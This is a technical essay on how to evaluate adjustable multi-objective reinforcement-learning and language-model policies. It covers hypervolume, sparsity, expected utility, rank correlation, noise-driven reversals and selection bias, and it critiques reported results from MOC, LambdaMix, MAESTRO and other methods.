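Lower sparsity is supposed to be better. The file-deletion agent's task success scores have gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.14. Its safety scores have gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, whose squares add up to 0.17. The sparsity is (0.14 + 0.17)/3, or about 0.103. If safety were scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the sparsity would be 5.71, and safety would account for 99 percent of it.

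Squaring penalizes one large gap more than several small ones. Park and Sung point out that if the two ends of the front stay fixed, sparsity is lowest when the points between them are evenly spaced. But the formula doesn't keep the ends fixed. Suppose training goes badly and the agent's four settings all become slight variations on B, at (0.81, 0.49), (0.80, 0.50), (0.79, 0.51) and (0.78, 0.52). Sparsity falls from 0.103 to 0.0002, an apparent 500-fold improvement, while hypervolume measured from (0, 0) falls from 0.60 to 0.42. If the settings become identical, only one distinct point is left, so N − 1 is 0 and the formula is undefined, though software may well print a 0.

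In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) report that several rival methods had a sparsity of 0 on a task where a simulated humanoid trades speed against effort. They take this as a sign of total collapse to one policy. The zeros are weak evidence by themselves because the table gives sparsity in units of 10,000 and rounds the rivals' values to two decimals. Ambadkar and colleagues' own value, 0.003, would also round to 0.00. Their plots are more convincing, since they show some of the rivals with only one or two Pareto-optimal points.

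Sparsity can also make a better front look worse, because a front that reaches further has wider gaps. Doubling a front's size in every direction quadruples its sparsity. On a task with a four-legged robot, Ambadkar and colleagues' method had nearly five times the hypervolume of a rival method, C-MORL (2.88 against 0.59), but almost six times the sparsity (0.75 against 0.13). Ambadkar and colleagues treat hypervolume and expected utility as the primary metrics and report sparsity only for comparison with earlier work.

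*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix sparsity by dividing each gap by the objective's range on the front before squaring it. The original agent then scores 0.245 and the collapsed one 0.222, where lower is better. Collapsing no longer improves the score enormously, but the collapsed agent still does slightly better because its points are perfectly even. The normalized metric measures only evenness, so readers also need the front's span.

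Two simpler measures have similar weaknesses. The non-dominated count is

ND(P) = number of points in P that no other point in P dominates

It is 4 for the file-deletion agent, and also 4 for the collapsed one. Mean pairwise distance averages the straight-line distance over all pairs of points:

MPD(P) = [2/(N(N − 1))] × Σ over pairs (distance between p and q)

For A, B, C and D it is about 0.52. It detects the collapse, but it gives too much weight to the ends of the front. An agent that produced only A and D, each at two of its four settings, would score 0.61 despite offering none of the compromises in between. The metric also doesn't measure quality. If an evaluator includes dominated settings, adding one at (0, 0), which fails at the task and also causes harm, raises the average from 0.52 to 0.68.

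### Expected utility

Expected utility comes closer to what an operator cares about. It assumes that users differ in the weight they want, draws that weight at random, and asks how high the combined score is on average:

EU(P) = average over w of the highest value of (1 − w)T + wS among the points in P

If all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the file-deletion agent has an expected utility of 0.7525. The fixed policy has 0.775, because its gains over the agent at middle weights exceed its losses near 0 and 1. E increased the hypervolume but does not increase expected utility, because the formula assumes that every user wants to maximize a weighted sum.

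Because the formula uses the highest value in the set, it assumes that the user always gets the best point for the requested weight. That is realistic for separately trained policies, since the operator can look up the scores and load the best one. But a conditioned policy produces whatever it has learned to produce at that weight, which may not be the best point in the set. De las Heras Molins and colleagues make this criticism, and in two of their three games, an agent that never received the weight had the highest expected utility.

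The remedy is to use the point v(w) that the policy actually reaches at weight w:

executed EU = average over w of w·v(w)

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) follow this division in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced C-MORL. They pick the best available policy when a method produces a set of policies, and use the executed results when it produces one conditioned policy.

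Measured scores are noisy, so the highest score among six equally good policies will on average be too high. This bias can affect comparisons between sets of policies too. Adikari and colleagues log the best return for each objective among recent training episodes, then take the maximum across policies for methods that have six and use the one policy's value for methods that have one. Their comparison with a rival that also has six policies is fair, but the single-policy methods have fewer chances to get a high score by luck.

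### What shuffled weights leave unchanged

The two agents from the first section show how much this distinction matters. They produce the same four behaviors at the weights 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but in different orders. The table adds the fixed policy for comparison.

| Agent | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Sparsity | Expected utility, best available | Expected utility, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order (A, B, C, D) | 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.800 | 0.792 |
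| Shuffled (C, A, D, B) | 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.800 | 0.617 |
| Fixed policy | 0.60 | undefined | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The two adjustable agents differ only in the last column. Non-dominated count and mean pairwise distance don't change with the order either. Even the ordered agent scores slightly below its best available score, because at w = 2/3 it produces C, although D has a higher combined score.

The best-available figure is still meaningful for the shuffled agent, because an operator who had measured all four settings could make a lookup table and use the setting labeled 0 whenever C was the right choice. The agent would then be as useful as the ordered one, as long as the table stayed accurate on new tasks.

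Bad settings can also fail to show up in the metrics. Suppose the agent has a fifth setting that scores (0.5, 0.4), which both B and C dominate. Its box lies inside theirs, so hypervolume stays at 0.60. The non-dominated count stays at 4, although it is now 4 out of 5. If the bad setting sits in the middle of five evenly spaced weights, with the others in order around it, an operator who asks for an even balance gets the lowest utility of the five. Executed expected utility is then 0.73, compared with 0.785 for the best available points.

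Standard practice is to discard dominated results before computing the metrics, which hides the settings that produced them. For a conditioned policy, Liu and colleagues run every weight on the grid, discard the dominated results, and compute hypervolume and sparsity from the rest. In a four-legged robot task with three objectives, they found that most weights of one conditioned policy, Q-Pensieve, led to dominated results. Its hypervolume was still only 7 percent below that of C-MORL, the best method. Its expected utility was 15 percent lower, which is a better estimate of what users would lose.

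But executed expected utility measures how good the outcomes are at each weight, whether or not the weight caused them. The fixed policy in the last row of the table gets 0.775, almost as much as the ordered agent's 0.792, although changing its weight has no effect. Detecting this problem requires comparing the order of the scores with the order of the weights, for example by rank correlation.

### Weight grids and comparable reports

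An evaluator can test only a finite number of weights, and the choice of grid affects the result. The best-available expected utility of the file-deletion agent is 0.817 on the three weights 0, 0.5 and 1, 0.766 on eleven evenly spaced weights and 0.754 on 101. The agent does best at the two extreme weights, which make up a large share of the average on a coarse grid. The fixed policy scores 0.775 on all three grids, which is below the agent's score on the first grid and above it on the other two.

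Grids of weights become coarser as the number of objectives grows. Liu and colleagues space their weights 0.01 apart for two objectives, 0.1 apart for three or four, and 0.5 apart for six or nine. This gives 101 combinations for two objectives but only 45 for nine, and each of those 45 gives weight to at most two objectives. Their nine-objective results therefore don't test a user who cares about three objectives at once. de las Heras Molins and colleagues use 30 evenly spaced combinations for three objectives.

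The number of points matters for hypervolume too, because adding a point can never lower it. Liu and colleagues varied how many policies C-MORL could store on a task with six objectives. Raising the limit from 20 to 200 increased hypervolume by 57 percent, from 2.34 to 3.67, but increased expected utility by only 6 percent, from 6.14 to 6.53. The best competing method had a hypervolume of 3.66, so C-MORL's lead in hypervolume depended on the higher limit. A comparison between two adjustable policies should use the same weights for both.

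The most useful thing a developer can publish is the full list of points, with the mean score on each objective, in its original units, for every weight tested, including the dominated settings. Anyone can then compute all of these metrics, using any reference point. If there is space only for summary numbers, hypervolume needs to be reported with its reference point, the scaling of each objective and the number of settings the evaluator discarded. Expected utility needs the weight grid and a statement of whether it was computed from the best available points or the executed ones. The developer also needs to explain how repeated training runs were handled. Park and Sung, for example, ran each method eight times and dropped the runs with the highest and lowest hypervolume before averaging.

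Without such details, even values for the same method on the same named task can be impossible to reconcile. For C-MORL on the two-objective version of the four-legged robot task, Liu and colleagues report a hypervolume of 313,000, while Ambadkar and colleagues report 59,000. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the difference to an older version of the simulator and a way of counting training steps that understated the training experience by a factor of six to eight. But some results for competing methods in their table, such as those for CAPQL on that robot, match Liu and colleagues' to the last digit, which suggests that the table mixes numbers from the two setups.

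## Measuring whether scores follow the weight

To test whether an objective's score rises with its weight, an evaluator has to record each score with the weight that produced it. Researchers have several measures, and the same policy can look excellent on one and useless on another. All of them are sensitive to noise. In a small test, noise can make a score seem to fall several times as its weight rises when the true score never falls, or make a policy that ignores its weight seem to respond to it.

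### Rank correlation, reversals and span

Rank correlation keeps only the order of the scores. The evaluator ranks the n settings by weight and again by score. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses the difference d between each setting's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares the settings two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (number of pairs)

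Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both 1 when the scores rise with the weight throughout, −1 when they fall throughout, and near 0 when the order of the scores is unrelated to the order of the weights. The shuffled file-deletion agent has safety scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 as the weight rises, so its score ranks are 3, 1, 4 and 2. The weight ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 10, which gives ρ = 0. Of the six pairs of scores, three rise with the weight and three fall, so τ is also 0.

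A reversal is a drop in score from one setting to the next, and span is the difference between the highest and lowest mean scores. The table applies these measures to the safety scores of four agents from the earlier sections, each at weights 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The collapsed agent shows only slight variations on behavior B across its settings, and the fixed policy always behaves the same way. The last column gives the average cosine similarity, which also uses task success.

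| Agent | Spearman | Kendall | Reversals | Span | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order (A, B, C, D) | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled (C, A, D, B) | 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Collapsed | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | undefined | undefined | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.83 |

Rank correlation measures only order, so the collapsed agent gets a perfect 1 even though its safety score moves by only 0.03. The shuffled agent does as well on span as the ordered one, because span doesn't depend on the order of the scores. Having no reversals doesn't show that a policy responds to the weight, since a policy that doesn't respond at all also has none. Here, rank correlation and span together are enough to identify the ordered agent.

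Counting reversals also ignores their size. Suppose an agent has eleven settings and its safety score rises steadily up to w = 0.9, then drops to its lowest value at w = 1. That is only one reversal, but it occurs at the setting a cautious operator is most likely to choose. Spearman's correlation falls to 0.5 and Kendall's to 0.64. Another agent might have five pairs of neighboring scores swapped by tiny amounts. It has five reversals, but its correlations are 0.95 and 0.82. The size of the largest fall, in the objective's own units, would be more useful to an operator than the number of reversals.

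In real policies too, how consistently a score rises with its weight can differ from how much it rises. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoid robots to walk in a style set by five weights, for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They report rank accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, which is (τ + 1)/2 if there are no ties. They also report the average slope of the score as its weight rises. With evenly spaced weights, the middle settings cancel out of that average, so it depends only on the two ends of the sweep.

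One training method had a slope of 0.009 for smoothness, so its score rose by about 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the full sweep of weights from 0.05 to 0.95. Its rank accuracy was 0.532, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from a random order. For foot clearance, the same method had a slope of 0.575 and a rank accuracy of 0.981. A competing method had a steeper slope, 0.790, but a lower rank accuracy, 0.876, possibly because its curves tend to level off sooner and the order of scores on a plateau is mostly noise.

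*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes an ordering score by rescaling Spearman's correlation to run from 0 to 1 and averaging it over objectives. On its largest resource-allocation problems, networks with higher hypervolume followed the weights less closely. On one of these problems, the network with the highest hypervolume (33.7 million) had an ordering score of 0.54, while the network with the lowest (7.9 million) had 0.82. If the rescaling is linear, 0.54 means an average correlation of 0.08. That average could combine an objective that responds well with another that moves in the wrong direction, so correlations are more useful when reported separately for each objective.

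### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats the weights w and the scores v as two arrows and measures how closely their directions agree:

cosine similarity = w·v / (length of w × length of v)

*PD-MORL* (2022), a method for training conditioned policies, uses cosine similarity during training, with estimated returns in place of measured scores. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out a serious gap in it as an evaluation measure, which is that it gives the size of a misalignment but not its direction. At equal weights, an agent that scores 0.8 on task success and 0.4 on safety gets 0.949, and so does an agent with those two scores swapped. The first is too reckless and the second too cautious, so the operator would want to correct them in opposite ways.

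The measure also has an odd maximum, which requires scores in the same proportion as the weights. At equal weights, an agent that scores 0.1 on both objectives gets a perfect 1, while behavior C, which scores 0.6 and 0.7, gets 0.997. The values also bunch together near the top of the range. In the table, the fixed policy's 0.83 looks good and is higher than the shuffled agent's result, even though the shuffled agent responds to its weight and the fixed policy doesn't.

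### The experiment on three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether standard metrics can detect control. They compared an agent that can follow the weight with two that can't, using three games with three rewards each. In Tetris, the agent is rewarded for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, it is rewarded for eating food and the corpses of other snakes, and penalized for dying. In the multiplayer battle game, or MOBA, it is rewarded for gaining experience and destroying towers, and penalized for dying.

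The conditioned agent receives the weights as an input, and training applies the same weights to its rewards. One comparison agent trains on a single combined reward. The other trains with changing weights, like the conditioned agent, but doesn't receive them as an input. For each kind of agent in each game, de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained 30 agents from different random seeds (the starting values for the randomness in training) and selected the best runs by game performance and by total reward at equal weights. They then ran the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced combinations of weights, and the others for 30 batches of games. They averaged each batch over 2,048 episodes in Tetris and 128 in the battle game, but only 4 in Snake, where 256 snakes play at once.

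| Game | Hypervolume, single reward | Hypervolume, weights unseen | Hypervolume, conditioned | Conditioned agent's Spearman correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | lines 0.874, dropping 0.733, rotating 0.695 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | avoiding death 0.959, food −0.160, corpses −0.655 |
| Battle game | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | experience 0.737, avoiding death 0.520, towers 0.056 |

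The conditioned agent had the best hypervolume only in Tetris. Cosine similarity distinguished it slightly better, but the margins were small compared with the variation across weights, and in Snake it tied with the single-reward agent at 0.783. Sparsity distinguished the conditioned agent in every game, but ranked it worst because its points were the most spread out.

In the battle game, the single-reward agent's hypervolume was 1.3302, close to the largest possible value. The scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the reference point was 0.1 beyond the worst of them, so the maximum is about 1.1³, or 1.331. The agent must therefore have come close to the best observed score on all three objectives at once. A strong player gains experience, destroys towers and stays alive, so there may be little to trade off in this game, and the single-reward agent's higher hypervolume correctly reflected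 better play.

The correlations show how well an operator could steer the conditioned agent. In Tetris, all three scores rose with their weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weights halfway through one game, from lines and dropping to rotation alone, and after a short lag the agent rotated its pieces much more often. In Snake, the agent responded strongly to the weight on staying alive, and backwards to the weight on corpses. The correlation for food is too small to distinguish from 0 with 30 points, and so is the one for towers in the battle game. (The paper marks the battle game's 0.520 as significant at p < 0.001. With 30 points the p-value should be about 0.003, which is still fairly strong evidence of a response.)

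The size of the rewards may explain part of the problem in Snake. Food earns 0.1 and a corpse 0.01, so a corpse is worth more to the agent only when its weight is over ten times that of food. At most of the 30 weight combinations, the agent has little reason to seek out corpses. This would explain a weak correlation, though not a negative one. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also suspect the reward design.

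The table covers only the best run for each kind of agent, so it doesn't show how much the correlations vary across seeds. These runs were selected for performance rather than correlation, so the selection doesn't obviously exaggerate how well the weight controls the conditioned agent. It could even understate that control, since total reward at equal weights may favor agents that play one good strategy whatever the weight. But a developer who repeats the training once can't assume correlations like those in Tetris.

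### Why a perfect agent can score below 1

With three objectives, low correlations don't always mean bad training. An earlier section showed that an exact maximizer's score on an objective can fall when that objective's weight rises, if the balance between the other two weights also changes. For example, suppose the file-deletion agent again has its third objective, saving the user's time, and always picks the behavior with the highest weighted score. Across all 36 combinations of weights in steps of 1/7, the Spearman correlation between weight and score is 0.94 for safety but only 0.47 for time and 0.43 for task success. A and B are the best behaviors for both task success and time, so moving weight between these two objectives usually doesn't change the agent's choice, and this lowers both correlations.

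By this standard, the 0.70 to 0.87 in Tetris might be close to the best possible or well short of it, and the 0.056 for towers might partly reflect objectives that are compatible. The −0.655 is harder to explain. Weights spread evenly over all combinations can in effect be divided into paths along which one weight rises and the other two keep their ratio. On such a path, an exact maximizer's score on an objective never falls as that objective's weight rises, so the correlation can't be negative, apart from small effects of the grid. However, the snakes compete with each other. If they all receive the same weights, changing the weights also changes each snake's opponents, and the proof assumes a fixed environment.

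Huang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by testing one weight at a time. They raise it in 15 steps and shrink the other four in proportion, so a perfect maximizer of the weighted style scores would have no reversals. (Their training also includes a fixed-weight reward for walking, which weakens this guarantee in the same way as a penalty for drift.) The sweep takes 75 tests for five objectives, but a low rank accuracy then has fewer explanations other than the policy failing to follow the weight.

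### How noise creates reversals

Suppose a policy's true safety rises in equal steps from 0.70 to 0.90 over eleven settings, where the score is the share of prompts it handles safely. The evaluator draws 200 new prompts for each setting. Near the middle of the curve, the standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

and the standard error of the difference between two neighboring scores is √2 times as large, or 0.04. The true difference is 0.02, half a standard error, so each neighboring pair has about a 31 percent chance of appearing in the wrong order. About three of the ten steps will look like reversals, although the policy has none. With 5,000 prompts per setting, the standard error of the difference shrinks to 0.008 and the chance to about 0.6 percent. Fewer than one such test in ten would show any reversal.

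The same noisy test measures the curve's overall trend much more reliably. With 200 prompts per setting, scores at the two ends of the curve differ by about five standard errors, and Spearman's correlation would typically be around 0.9. The same policy can therefore show three reversals in ten and a correlation of 0.9, and we can't tell from either figure whether the reversals are real.

Noise also creates span. If a policy ignores its weight and handles 80 percent of prompts safely at every setting, the highest and lowest of eleven scores will still differ by about 0.09 on average, and about five of the ten steps will be reversals. Karouzos and Aletras tested four rival conditioned methods on four language models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which gives 32 sweeps of eleven settings when each objective is counted separately. The sweeps average 4.7 reversals, close to the number expected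 if the weight had no effect. Some of these policies did respond to the weight, including one with a single harmlessness reversal and a fairly wide span, but many sweeps are consistent with no response.

When a test set is small, a precise-looking span can be meaningless. On another of their tasks, a model rewrites comments to hide personal details, and a second model judges whether each of 111 rewrites still reveals them. One method's span on this score is 0.0090, or 1/111, which is the difference a single comment makes.

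Tests with few settings have a similar weakness. In *HiPP-Prune*, Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2026) trained a policy that decides which parts of an image-and-text model to remove, with weights on resistance to hallucination, accuracy and compression. They tested four settings and concluded that one agent "can generalize across the entire Pareto front without retraining." But hallucination resistance and accuracy each fall once as their weights rise, and each varies by about 2 percentage points across the settings. Four scores in random order would fall at most once half the time. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5 percent, which would fit a test of 200 questions, and each would then have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The policy may well respond to its weights, but four scores without error bars can't establish that it does.

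### Getting more out of the same test

The cheapest improvement is to use the same prompts at every setting. Some prompts are easy and others hard whatever the weight, and this shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator compares two settings prompt by prompt. For scores X and Y on the same prompts,

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a comparison of two models in which pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, and calls the reduction "free". *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general. Pairing should help more with two settings of one policy than with two unrelated models, because the settings produce more similar responses. In the 200-prompt example, suppose that one step up in weight changes the response from unsafe to safe on 4 percent of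 prompts and from safe to unsafe on 2 percent. Using the same prompts at both settings then reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.04 to 0.017, and the chance of an apparent reversal from 31 to about 12 percent.

Pairing gives more precise estimates of the steps between settings, but not of the curve's height. If the 200 prompts happen to be easy, every setting will look too safe. Related prompts, such as several questions about one passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error for such cases.

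A bootstrap gives an interval for any quantity computed from the paired scores. The evaluator draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, keeps all eleven scores of each drawn prompt together, and recomputes the curve and the quantity of interest. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results forms the interval. This works well for the difference between two particular settings, but less well for the number of reversals or the span, because resampling adds a second layer of noise that tends to push both up. An evaluator who checks all ten steps also needs a stricter standard than 95 percent for each, or false alarms will be common.

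If there is good reason to expect a monotone curve, isotonic regression gives a better estimate of it. The method averages neighboring scores that are out of order to find the closest curve without reversals. Scores of 0.70, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.78 become 0.70, 0.725, 0.725 and 0.78. The fitted curve can't have a reversal, so it isn't evidence of monotonicity, and a developer who publishes it should publish the raw scores too. The evaluator can still use the fitted curve to test for monotonicity, by simulating many noisy results from it and checking how often they stray from monotone order as far as the measured scores did. If they rarely do, the measured reversals are probably real.

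A claim about a training method requires several seeds, because testing one run on more prompts doesn't show how another run would turn out. Huang and colleagues trained each method from three seeds. With one method, rank accuracy for arm swing averaged 0.746 with a standard deviation of 0.156 between seeds, so one run could look well ordered and the next nearly random. With another, the slope for energy use was 0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.039, so even its sign is uncertain. An operator who plans to use one particular trained policy needs to test that policy on many prompts instead, because the average across training runs doesn't matter to its users.

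### Choosing the points that look best

A developer who tests many settings and publishes only the non-dominated ones will make the policy look better than it is, because luck helps a point to survive. Suppose a policy ignores its weight, and its eleven measured points differ only by independent errors on two objectives. The average number of non-dominated points among them is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 ≈ 3.0

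A policy that behaves the same at every setting will seem to offer three tradeoffs by chance. The four rival methods that Karouzos and Aletras tested on helpfulness and harmlessness averaged 2.8 non-dominated settings out of eleven. Their own method had between seven and eleven, far more than chance would explain.

Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, separates three errors that noise can cause. It can put a dominated point on the front, remove a point that belongs there, or lead a user to pick the wrong point from an otherwise correct front. Branke added increasing noise to a fixed set of solutions and computed the average cost for users with different weights, where lower is better. As the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the apparent cost of the best-looking solutions fell from 12.75 to 7.06, while the true cost of the solutions those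 users would have picked rose from 12.96 to 13.41. A metric computed from the noisy scores therefore improves as the test gets noisier, even though users' choices get worse.

The remedy is to choose on one set of prompts and measure on another. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) shows why this takes some care with fronts. A point that is non-dominated on the first set may be dominated on the second. Dropping it makes the result look too good again, because a user who trusted the first set might have picked that point. The paper therefore reports two fronts on the new data. The optimistic front drops the chosen points that turn out to be dominated, while the pessimistic front assumes the user ends up with the worst of the chosen points.

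The experiment tuned a standard classifier for precision and recall by trying random configurations. As the number of configurations grew from 50 to 500, the hypervolume on the data used to choose among them rose from 0.566 to 0.656. On held-out data, the optimistic value rose from 0.583 to 0.638, but the pessimistic value rose only from 0.565 to 0.572. In the pessimistic case, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from choosing among more candidates with noisy scores.

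A developer who reports all eleven fixed settings of an adjustable policy needs no such selection. But developers also choose among training runs, checkpoints and weight grids, often using the same prompts they later use to compute the published curve. They must not use the held-out prompts for any of these choices, because choosing between two runs based on those prompts biases the winner's scores on them as well.

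## Language-model experiments scored by reward models

In 2026, three teams published tests of language models with a control weight, and each tested a different part of what the weight is supposed to do. He and colleagues checked whether the results follow the order of the settings. Karouzos and Aletras counted reversals and measured spans, while Lee and colleagues measured how well a policy performs at each weight. Reward models graded most of the responses, and usually the same models had supplied the training signal, so most of these results show control over a learned score.

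| | MOC | LambdaMix | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the weight enters | Markers in the prompt | Mixture of two adapters | Plain English in the prompt |
| Main base models | Llama 2 7B | Four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters | Llama 2 7B |
| Weights in training | Eleven fixed values | Both ends, the middle and one random value | Random draws that shift toward badly served weights |
| Weights in the main test | The same eleven | Eleven | Eleven |
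| Measure of order | Kendall's tau on an angle | Reversals and span | None |

The MOC method comes from He and colleagues, LambdaMix from Karouzos and Aletras, and MAESTRO from Lee and colleagues. The MOC and MAESTRO results are not independent evidence, because both teams started from the same base model, drew prompts from the same collection of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and apparently used the same small reward models, which other researchers had built on GPT-2.

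### Training toward target scores

MOC, short for Multi-Objective Control, maximizes a weighted sum but also penalizes the policy for missing a target. At each step the model answers prompts marked with one of the eleven weights, and the reward models score the answers. He and colleagues then put each score on a common scale:

normalized score = (score − running mean) / (2 × running standard deviation) + 1

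The penalty applies when the mean squared difference between the normalized scores and the weights exceeds 0.1. On this scale, a weight of 1 sets the target at the objective's running mean, 0.5 sets it one standard deviation below the mean, and 0 sets it two standard deviations below.

This has a consequence that matters for safety. While the penalty is active, the update treats each objective as if it had the weight

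c₁ × w − c₂ × (R − w)

where w is the requested weight, R is the normalized score, and c₁ and c₂ are the shares that the algorithm gives to the weighted sum and the penalty. If the weight on harmlessness is 0 and R is positive, the result is negative (or zero when c₂ is), so training pushes harmlessness down instead of ignoring it. That widens the span, but an operator who asks for pure helpfulness may get a model that is more harmful than helpfulness requires. In LambdaMix and MAESTRO, a weight of 0 only removes the objective from the sum.

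On humor and helpfulness, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.176, compared with 6.769 for a set of separately trained policies and 6.692 for Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which writes target reward values into the prompt and trains by imitation. MOC's lead over RiC was much smaller on harmlessness and helpfulness, the pair that involves safety, at about 10 percent (10.220 against 9.257).

Surprisingly, one shared model beat separate policies that were each trained for a single weight. This may be partly because He and colleagues trained separate policies at only five weights, and fewer points usually dominate less area. The separate policies may also have been far from the best achievable scores, which would make them a poor benchmark for judging how close a conditioned policy comes to the optimum.

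He and colleagues also tested what each half of the method contributes, using Qwen2.5 7B as the base model. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so each tau corresponds to a number of correctly ordered pairs. The full method ordered 54 pairs correctly, the weighted sum alone 43, and the penalty alone 28, which is about what random ordering would give. The monotonicity theorem comes closest to covering the weighted-sum version, yet that version put 12 pairs out of order. Its training errors were evidently large enough that much of the guarantee did not hold in practice.

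### What a tau of 1.00 covers

MOC and the separately trained policies each had a tau of 1.00 on both objective pairs. The merged models of Rewarded Soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, and RiC scored 0.78 and 0.91. MOC therefore did not outperform every baseline, although He and colleagues write that it "significantly outperforms all the baselines" on this measure.

The p-values are 0.017 for the separate policies and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for MOC. Both systems' scores lined up perfectly with their settings, so the p-values differ only because the separate policies were tested at five settings and MOC at eleven. If n scores are in random order, the chance that they line up perfectly in one direction or the other is 2/n!, which is 2/120 for five settings and about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for eleven.

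A more serious limitation is that the tau is based on the balance between the two scores, not on their levels. For each setting, He and colleagues draw a line from the reference point (−2, −2) to the pair of scores and rank the settings by the angle of that line. Suppose an operator puts more weight on safety, and the agent's scores move from 0.8 on task success and 0.5 on safety to 0.4 and 0.45. Safety has fallen, but task success has fallen further, so the angle rises from 42 to 46 degrees (or from 32 to 48 if measured from the origin), and the two settings count as correctly ordered.

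A reversal can go undetected in this way only if one setting dominates the other, as the first does here. If neither dominates, a larger angle always means that one score went up and the other went down. So a tau of 1.00 together with eleven non-dominated settings would prove there were no reversals. He and colleagues plot the points but don't report how many are non-dominated, so the tau alone doesn't establish the direction claim.

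The three-objective test is more informative because it computes tau separately for each score. Over eleven combinations of weights, MOC's tau was 0.828 for harmlessness, 0.648 for humor and 0.506 for helpfulness, compared with 0.229, 0.428 and 0.343 for RiC. Several combinations give an objective the same weight, which limits tau to about 0.95 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 0.93 for humor, and even an exact maximizer can fall below these limits when there are three objectives. MOC's harmlessness score therefore followed its weight quite closely, while its helpfulness score followed only loosely.

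### Weights absent from training

An operator can choose any weight, but MOC trains on only eleven, so He et al. drew four groups of random weights and tested each group on both objective pairs. MOC's tau was 1.000 in all eight tests, while RiC's ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. RiC's values are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests five weights per group. Five scores would fall into the requested order by chance once in 120 tries, so chance does not explain eight perfect results. As before, the results are limited because tau ranks angles. The training weights also include 0 and 1, so every new weight lies between two training weights.

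The hypervolumes from this test are hard to reconcile with the main results. MOC's lead over RiC shrinks to between 2 and 21 percent on humor and helpfulness, and grows to between 35 and 60 percent on harmlessness and helpfulness. He and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of numbers, because the random weights don't span the whole front. But incomplete coverage should make the hypervolumes smaller, and MOC's are larger than in the main results, so the reference point has probably changed as well. The size of MOC's lead is therefore not a stable measure of how much better it is than RiC.

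LambdaMix provides a harder test of untrained weights, although Karouzos and Aletras don't present it as one. Their training cycles through four weights: the two ends, the middle and one random draw. All four start at the middle and spread out during the 500 updates. For the two ends, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger at update s is

10^(−8s/150)

After 30 updates, the larger weight is already 0.975. After that, about three quarters of the updates use weights very close to 0, 0.5 or 1, while the fourth weight moves gradually from the middle toward one end. The settings between the middle and the other end get almost no direct training. Yet on two of the four base models, the math task produced eleven non-dominated settings and no reversals. The adapter mixture probably helps, because the model's parameters change in proportion to the weight, so an untrained setting is a blend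 of two trained ones.

MAESTRO draws its weights from a continuous range, so it rarely uses exactly the same one twice. Lee and colleagues went further and changed the objectives. They used the same instruction format to ask a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humor and helpfulness. The policy still traced most of a front, over a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. It had apparently learned something general about following stated priorities.

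### Reversals and spans on four base models

Karouzos and Aletras ran LambdaMix on more models than the other two teams and published reversal counts for each model. In the first task, the model answers 1,354 safety-sensitive prompts, and two reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second, the model solves 300 math problems while obeying two constraints on format, length or wording. Programs check those answers, so the second task uses no reward model. They mainly compare LambdaMix with prompt conditioning, which states the weights in the prompt and trains on the same number of responses.

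| Task | Base model | LambdaMix reversals | LambdaMix spans | Prompt conditioning reversals | Prompt conditioning spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness / harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 0 / 0 | 3.743 / 4.939 | 5 / 5 | 0.432 / 0.459 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0 / 3 | 0.787 / 0.319 | 6 / 3 | 0.476 / 0.153 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 1 / 0 | 1.931 / 1.982 | 3 / 2 | 0.300 / 0.379 |
| | Qwen3.6 27B | 1 / 0 | 1.108 / 1.684 | 5 / 1 | 0.418 / 1.205 |
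| Accuracy / compliance | Olmo 3 7B | 0 / 0 | 0.573 / 0.485 | 4 / 5 | 0.043 / 0.032 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 2 / 0 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 5 / 6 | 0.063 / 0.030 |
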